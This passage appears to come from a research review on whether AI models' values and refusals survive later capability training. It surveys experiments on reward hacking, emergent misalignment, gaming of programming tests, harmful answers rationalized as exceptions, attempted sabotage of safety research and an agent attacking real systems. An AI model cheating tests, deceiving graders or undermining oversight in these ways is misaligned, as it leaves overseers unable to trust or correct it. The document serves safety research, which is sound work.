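A second reply is that later training does nothing to support good values, but that this is not a problem. If honesty makes no difference to the score on a coding task, training creates no pressure to change it. In the toy model, a value that doesn't affect the score doesn't change.

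A disposition can affect the loss even when the training data never touch on it. Soligo (2025) gives an example from emergent misalignment. A model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay well behaved otherwise, but to get this result the researchers had to penalize changes in its behavior on other subjects. Mixing in good advice on those subjects did not work. Without the penalty, training favored a broad change in behavior, because it was more stable and reduced the loss on the medical data more efficiently. This put pressure on the model's behavior even on subjects absent from the data, such as money or violence.

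Even training on harmless examples can weaken refusals. After Bach and colleagues trained models on a random selection of such examples, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against Qwen, up from 2.1%, and 9.8% against Llama, up from 3.2%. With examples of moderate gradient, the rates were 5.8% and 4.9%, so the damage depends a good deal on which harmless data developers use. *Selective Generalization* reports a consistent tradeoff between capability gains and alignment, and finds that adding alignment data to the training mix is not enough. It also cites a remark in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 that training on data about AI safety had made the model less aligned.

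Training can change a value even without steadily pushing it in one direction. Suppose, again as an invented example, that each batch of training data randomly shifts a value of strength 1 up or down by 0.01. Random shifts partly cancel, so after 10,000 batches the typical displacement is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, as large as the value itself. If something also reverses 1% of the displacement at each step, the typical displacement never exceeds about 0.07. Even this weak correction would be enough to preserve the value, but without any correction, a long training run could lose it by chance.

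This reply is therefore not true in general, though it may hold for some values. Most of the evidence against it is about refusals, and when Domingues and colleagues briefly trained models on good answers, the models' broader behavior hardly changed.

### Wanting to be corrected

The last reply addresses the central point of the self-correction argument, because people could check a model's values even though the laws of physics don't. If a model wants its values to match what its developers intended, it has a reason to tell them that it wants users to depend on it, and to let them remove that desire. Alignment researchers call a model corrigible if it accepts such correction.

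Critics answer that the wish to be corrected is itself a value, so developers first have to instill it, and firmly enough that it prevails over the others. Training can also get it slightly wrong, as with any other value. A model might learn to want its developers to be satisfied, which is nearly the same thing until the model can satisfy them with a false report. Nothing would then correct the error, because correction depended on the wish that training got wrong.

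The optimists' best answer is that a model's wish to be corrected doesn't have to be perfect. A new doctor who is vain about some things but sincerely wants to hear about her mistakes will probably improve, and may even become less vain. A roughly corrigible model could improve in the same way, because each correction would make the next one easier. Other values lack this advantage, because they don't lead a model to seek correction when they are flawed.

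However, corrigibility works only for flaws that people can see. In the sycophancy example, the raters rewarded flattery because they liked it, so if the model asks them whether anything is wrong with it, they will say it is doing fine. Long runs of training on mathematics also give the model few occasions to accept a correction to its values, so they do little to maintain its wish to be corrected. Corrigibility can support the coupling claim only if developers keep checking the model's values.

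### What each side should expect from further training

These arguments differ most clearly in what they predict about later training. Training is neutral toward a value if the model earns the same reward with or without it, and opposes the value if the model earns more by acting against it. For example, training opposes honesty if it gives full marks to a program that only appears to work.

| Later training | If values are coupled to capability | If the critics are right |
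|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Good behavior lasts without upkeep as skill rises | Good behavior drifts, and drifts further in longer runs |
| Opposing | The model gives up values slowly, or only on the tasks that reward it | The model gives up values quickly and on many subjects, while its skill keeps rising |
| Neutral, after slight damage to both a skill and a value | Both recover | The skill recovers and the value doesn't |

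The last row would test the self-correction asymmetry most directly. Researchers could give one model a small flaw in its arithmetic and a slight tendency to flatter, train it further on engineering tasks that require arithmetic but neither reward nor penalize flattery, and see which flaw remains.

Both Millidge's view and the elasticity theory imply that what a model learned in pretraining will outlast what developers added later, so confirming this would not show which side is right. The sides disagree about whether pretraining taught good behavior or only good judgment, so a test has to measure what the model does. Ji and colleagues' results also suggest that larger models will revert to their pretrained behavior faster, whereas optimists expect values to hold at least as well in more capable models.

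Neutral training is a fairer test of the coupling claim than training against a value, since few optimists would expect a value to survive unlimited training against it. But neutral training is hard to arrange, because even ordinary programming tasks may include a few that a model can pass by cheating. The run also has to be long enough to make the model clearly more capable, or its values will have had little chance to fall behind its capabilities.

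## What happens to values and refusals under further training

Several recent experiments test these predictions on a small scale. In some, the later training had little or nothing to do with the model's values, and in others it rewarded the model for acting against them.

### A model that learned its values from the start

Most of the models in the removal studies learned to refuse after they had learned nearly everything else. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models in a way that comes much closer to joint training in the strong sense. They selected about 10% of the pretraining documents, half harmful and half ordinary, and had another language model write a short first-person comment on each in light of a written set of values, called a constitution. The new models learned to predict both the documents and the comments. The marker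 that introduces each comment also opens the assistant's replies in the later chat training, so that the assistant would take on the commentator's character.

The commentator is similar to the narrator that Aydin and colleagues proposed, but it appeared in only one document in ten. Its comments made up about 0.55% of the training text.

The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some versions trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one trained on them only in midtraining, the last stage of pretraining, and others never trained on them. All then received the same chat training. The researchers tested them on moral dilemmas with two options, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a drug trial or hide them to keep a life-saving drug available. The versions with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values,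 while the others favored learning and creativity. Early comments also reduced risky choices by about 19 percentage points compared with comments in midtraining alone.

Refusals followed a different pattern. Adding comments only in midtraining protected against jailbreaks at least as well as adding them early. Adding more safety examples to the chat training made the models refuse more harmful requests but hardly changed their choices in the dilemmas.

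When Minder and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction, all the models became easy to jailbreak. The edit damaged their values much less than their refusals. Their value scores got worse, but the versions with early comments kept their lead.

### Chemistry lessons

Minder and colleagues then trained each finished model on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Value scores fell in every version, though the versions with early comments still scored highest. Refusals weakened far more. In one test set, about 2% of harmful requests succeeded before the chemistry training and 20% to 60% succeeded afterwards, depending on the version, with no clear protection from early comments.

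Removal experiments target refusals, so it is unsurprising if values survive them better. The chemistry training targeted neither, yet the same run nearly destroyed some models' refusals while preserving the differences in their values. If refusals simply expressed a model's values, the versions with better values should have kept more of their refusals. The separation between values and refusals is therefore not just a result of what attackers target.

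The two measurements are not fully comparable, however. The researchers measured values by the probability a model gave to each listed option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. They measured refusals from written replies. Chemistry lessons could change how a model writes without much changing which of two options it gives the higher probability. The models also lost the ability to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to begin the answers for them, and the size of the fall in value scores is therefore uncertain. The ranking after the chemistry training is more reliable, because the researchers scored every version the same way. But choosing the better option on a test is closer to moral judgment than to conduct.

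Replaying 3,000 safety examples from the earlier chat training, one for every twenty chemistry samples, repaired most of the damage. The success rate of harmful requests returned to about 2% in all versions, and the value scores also recovered. This resembles the toy model with the added term *m*, in which a little continued training on a value keeps it in place. The result is good news for developers, but the coupling claim is that values will last without such training, and here they partly faded without it.

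### Midtraining and realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, is less encouraging. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well in difficult situations, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The documents included invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, programming and related questions, with no safety training.

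On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy that read about good AIs did best and the copy that read about bad ones did worst. This difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. The two copies scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The copy that read about good AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

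Both midtrained copies scored at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI alignment more prominent to the model, whichever behavior they described.

The difference on familiar questions survived the reasoning training, so it seems mainly to have failed to extend to unfamiliar ones. Some of the difference was probably lost too, because OpenAI reports that the effects of the bad examples tended to disappear during that training.

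These findings are consistent with those of Minder and colleagues, whose midtraining-only version also made no better choices in the dilemmas than a model without comments. OpenAI's documents also described what various AIs did, whereas the comments were written in the voice that the assistant would later use. Minder and colleagues found that early comments improved choices in the dilemmas only when the chat training used the same kind of voice. But they showed this improvement in a small model that never went through reinforcement learning, and they describe whether it would survive such training as an open problem.

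### Harmless training and agent conduct

A model's conduct as an agent can also fade under harmless training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started from two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave better as agents. Both had been trained on answers, written by Claude, that apply a philosophy of impermanence. The idea was that a model less attached to its own continuation would be less likely to harm people or leak data to serve its own ends. One version had also been midtrained on documents about this philosophy.

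De la Fuente and Conmy trained both versions further on generic instructions and measured how often each killed someone or leaked data in simulated scenarios. Misconduct rose back toward the original model's level. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

This is stronger evidence for the critics than the loss of refusals in the chemistry experiment, because the behavior that faded was good conduct in situations where nobody had asked for harm. However, Qwen itself had written the answers to the generic instructions, which may have pulled the trained versions back toward Qwen's earlier behavior. The good conduct was also added late, so the result is weak evidence about values that a model acquires early.

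When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the generic examples into the value training from the start, the model kept both its good conduct and most of its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. When they added the examples afterwards, the exam score recovered but the conduct deteriorated. They also report that conduct learned from the mixture survived later training better than conduct learned from the value examples alone, though they call their detailed comparisons suggestive. Training values and ordinary skills together seems to have helped here, even late in the model's development.

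### Two preferences under the same training

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared how several trained values fared in the same model. They taught GPT-OSS-20B a constitution with five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The cheese and America rules make it easier to track the effects of training, because the original model had neither preference. The training combined documents about the constitution, example answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded answers consistent with it.

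The main experiments rewarded the model for breaking the rules, but there were also controls without that reward, including one that used ordinary requests and some harmful ones that the model was still supposed to refuse. After this control, the models chose a listed cheese 90.0–99.7% of the time but the American option only 18.8–89.0% of the time. The range for the American option is wide partly because the models had different starting points, as some had received less training on the constitution than others.

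In a control that gives a cleaner comparison, researchers spent 50 steps teaching bug fixing to two models that had almost always chosen American companies. They restored the tests before grading so that the models couldn't pass by editing them. The preference for American companies fell to 59.5% in one model and 77.0% in the other. Both models also lied more often when pressed to state a falsehood, with rates rising from 18.6% to 25.2% and from 18.2% to 22.7%. Their rate of harmful actions as agents did not rise. Researchers did only one run per model, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

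If later training simply pulled a model back toward its earlier state, as the elasticity theory suggests, both invented preferences should have faded. One possible explanation for the difference is that hardly anything in ordinary training concerns cheese, whereas many ordinary answers call for an even-handed comparison of products or countries. Later training would then be more likely to change a broad value than a narrow one, because more of that training is relevant to it. If this conjecture is right, values such as honesty would be especially vulnerable, because they affect almost everything a model does.

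Giving a reason for the rules didn't protect them either. One version of the constitution derived every other rule, including the one about cheese, from loyalty to America. But in the control with ordinary requests, the preference for cheese outlasted the loyalty meant to justify it.

### Rewarding broken rules

In one of the main experiments, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests presented as mathematics problems, while still penalizing answers to the same requests in plain language. The table gives the share of new harmful requests, in mathematical form, that received a seriously harmful answer:

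| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No character training | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character training | near 0% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Character training, with the constitution still rewarded on other requests | near 0% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Training on the constitution slowed the change but did not prevent it. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule wasn't responsible for the delay. The delay may have occurred because all the character-trained models began with almost no harmful answers for the reward to strengthen.

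The models retained knowledge of their rules. By the end of the further training, 92% of the harmful answers from character-trained models followed reasoning that explained why the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without character training. One model's reasoning described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Reminding the models of their constitution made them somewhat safer but did not restore most of the safety they had lost. So a model can retain knowledge of a rule after training removes the rule's influence on its behavior, and it may use that knowledge to find an exception.

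Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's values may have contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents broke rules they knew. In one, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems while arguing that they were simulated. The researchers did not test this explanation on the models involved.

Some of the character remained, since lying under pressure rose in the model without character training but barely changed in the others. However, every model took harmful actions as an agent more often than before. The rate was 6–11 points lower in the control without the harmful reward, so the reward caused the increase. These results don't match either side's prediction well. The models eventually gave up the rule that training opposed, and some of their other behavior also got worse, but much of it did not change.

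### Cheating on programming tasks

Another experiment used reward hacking as the opposing pressure. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on programming tasks with exploitable scoring, then gave them new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate of the model without character training rose from 3% to 38%. After the same training, the two character-trained models cheated in 52% and 13% of cases, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

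The researchers also tried to keep the models following the constitution during this training. About a quarter of the text the models produced in each step answered questions about the constitution's rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations, and a judge rewarded answers that followed those rules. This didn't reduce cheating on programming tasks, but it did on written tasks with an exploitable grading rule. The two models cheated on 26% and 24% of those written tasks, compared with 37% for both when ordinary chat replaced the constitution questions.

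Continued safety training helped in conversation, where the researchers applied it, but not in programming, where the model was rewarded for the opposite behavior. Replaying earlier training examples had worked well against the side effects of chemistry training, which did not reward the model for breaking its rules. Developers probably need to reward honesty in the same tasks where a model can earn reward by cheating.

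### Reward hacking and wider misconduct

Learning to cheat on training tasks can also lead a model to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), the researchers gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks and then trained them on tasks they could exploit. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety research.

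Here the models produced the bad examples themselves, without anyone choosing them, and a faulty test rewarded them. Training aimed at programming skill can therefore damage broad values as a side effect.

Reward hacking does not always cause wider misconduct. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned to cheat, but flagrant misconduct on general questions stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training. Yudelson and colleagues, who built the programming tasks that Khursheed's team used, had also reported reward hacking without flagrant misalignment. The studies that did and did not find wider misconduct differ in their models and in how those models learned about cheating, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

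The context in which a model cheats seems to matter too. In the Anthropic study, a variant of inoculation prompting reduced the spread. In this method, developers instruct the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave later without the instruction. A plausible explanation is that a model can play different characters, and cheating on request fits that of an obedient assistant, so training is less likely to strengthen a dishonest character.

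### Reinforcing good traits

The effects of rewarding good behavior may spread to other situations, as the effects of rewarding bad behavior can. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the data in a normal run of reinforcement learning with realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and business. In these conversations, they rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risk, and openness to correction. Another model received the same amount of training without these conversations. The model trained with them scored better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53.

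The improvement came from the reward rather than the conversation topics. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on the tests they checked. The trait model refused more often in everyday chats (2.7% compared with 1.5%), but it still scored better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

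They then fine-tuned the trait model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model from before the reinforcement learning. The table shows how far the scores fell, on scales where higher is better:

| Test | Fall in the earlier model | Fall in the trait model |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health questions for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
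| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules of conduct | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily, but its behavior on other subjects worsened much less. This is close to the coupling claim's prediction that training against a value changes the model's behavior mainly on the tasks that reward the change.

The comparison doesn't show that the good traits caused this resistance. The trait model had gone through a full run of reinforcement learning, 95% of it on ordinary tasks, and the comparison model had gone through none. Perhaps any long run makes a model's existing behavior harder to change. To find out, the researchers would need to give the same harmful fine-tuning to the model that received equal training without the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out this limitation.

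They did use the better comparison for harmful instructions. When a prompt told each model to play a careless medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice. Reinforcing good traits therefore made the model more resistant to harmful influence, at least from prompts, which don't change its weights.

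If long reinforcement learning does entrench whatever behavior a model already has, that is a reason for optimism only when the behavior is good. A model that starts such a run with a habit of flattery might keep it just as firmly.

### When early goals persist or block later ones

It would help to know in advance which early goals will last. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small networks that learned to reach colored shapes in mazes. A network might first earn a reward for reaching red crosses and then, in a second stage of equal length, for reaching black rings. Afterwards, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the network reached first. They tested 108 networks, each on 276 pairs of objects.

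Goals from the first stage often persisted. A network that had learned to seek crosses still valued them after a stage that contained none. When the goals of the two stages shared a feature, the network came to value that feature more and valued the new feature less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a target V. If w is the list of weights and φ marks the object's features with ones and everything else with zeros, then a stage of training changes the weights to

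w′ = w + ((V − φ·w) / |φ|²) φ

The difference V − φ·w is how far the object's value falls short of the target. An object here has two features, a color and a shape, so |φ|² is 2 and each feature receives half of the shortfall. This version leaves out a part of their model that lets networks learn some features more readily than others. With V = 2 and all weights starting at 0, the results are:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
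|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After training on red crosses, a red ring already has a value of 1 because of its color, so the second stage has only half as much to add. The ring shape ends up with a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. The cross keeps its weight because nothing in the second stage depends on it.

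The same mechanism could work in favor of good values. Suppose a model already has a motive to report its results accurately, and later training rewards accurate reports. The existing motive would already produce the rewarded behavior, so training would do less to create a new one, such as a motive to please the grader. That would be a reason to teach values before skills. But an early motive to please the grader could likewise prevent an honest motive from forming, and the mechanism doesn't protect honesty when later training rewards dishonesty.

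Brown and Young's networks have only 4.8 million weights. The researchers ran each training sequence once, with no more than two stages, and the second stage never penalized the first goal. Their results show that early goals can last through neutral training, but the faded preference for America shows that a language model's goals don't always last. The order of the stages had a modest effect overall, since the statistical model used to predict the networks' choices did nearly as well when order was left out.

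### Growth in capability

The dispute is ultimately about models that become much more capable, and most of these experiments involved little growth in capability:

| Study | Largest model | Later training | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young | 4.8 million weights | 3 million steps in mazes | New goal, similar mazes |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion weights | 60,000 chemistry samples | Could no longer answer with a single letter |
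| Khursheed and colleagues | 20 billion weights | 50–120 steps of reinforcement learning | After reward hacking, better on one programming test and worse on another |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | 32 billion weights | Generic instructions | Recovered a lost exam score |
| OpenAI's midtraining study | Similar to o4-mini | Full reasoning training | Scores as expected for its size |

OpenAI's midtraining study comes closest to the growth in question because its models went through realistic training in mathematics and programming. Alignment improved during this training on every chat test except the blackmail scenario, although none of the training was about safety. That counts against the view that training for capability steadily makes behavior worse. But these models had no safety training to lose, and they may have improved partly because they understood the questions better. The exception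 also matters because the blackmail scenario gives the model a strong incentive to misbehave.

Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effects of training against scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers don't share) weakened only slightly under further training for capability. They suggest that character may last longer when later training doesn't reward the opposite behavior. This seems reasonable, although their own control, which used ordinary programming, shows that some values can weaken even then.

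The advantage of early comments over midtraining in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas rose from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion weights to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which is some reason for optimism about larger models. But the larger model also trained on five times as much text, so size may not be the cause, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The increase also concerns how well the values took hold, not how well they survive later training. Minder and colleagues did not find that early comments protected refusals better at either size.

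Comparisons between released models have a similar problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores for good traits rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. But developers also change how they train each new model to behave, so the scores don't show whether the values would have lasted without that work. Likewise, misconduct in a new model doesn't by itself show that greater capability caused it.

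The experiments also don't test long periods of further training. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A run of 60,000 samples or 120 steps is tiny by comparison. A value that weakens slightly in a short run might level off or keep weakening in a longer one, and these experiments can't show which.

The evidence is mixed on whether values taught in one setting extend to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on good traits in health conversations alone, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Khursheed and colleagues' rule against gaming evaluations reduced cheating on written tasks. But on a set of repository-level programming tasks, models with this rule cheated about as often as the original model before any training that rewarded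 cheating.

In both cases, the model could already write programs when it learned the values. For the coupling claim, the most important question is whether values extend to skills the model learns later. Researchers could teach a model to report its mistakes, then train it to do something it couldn't do before, such as run a simulated laboratory, without rewarding or penalizing honesty. They could then check whether it reports a contaminated sample that only it has noticed.
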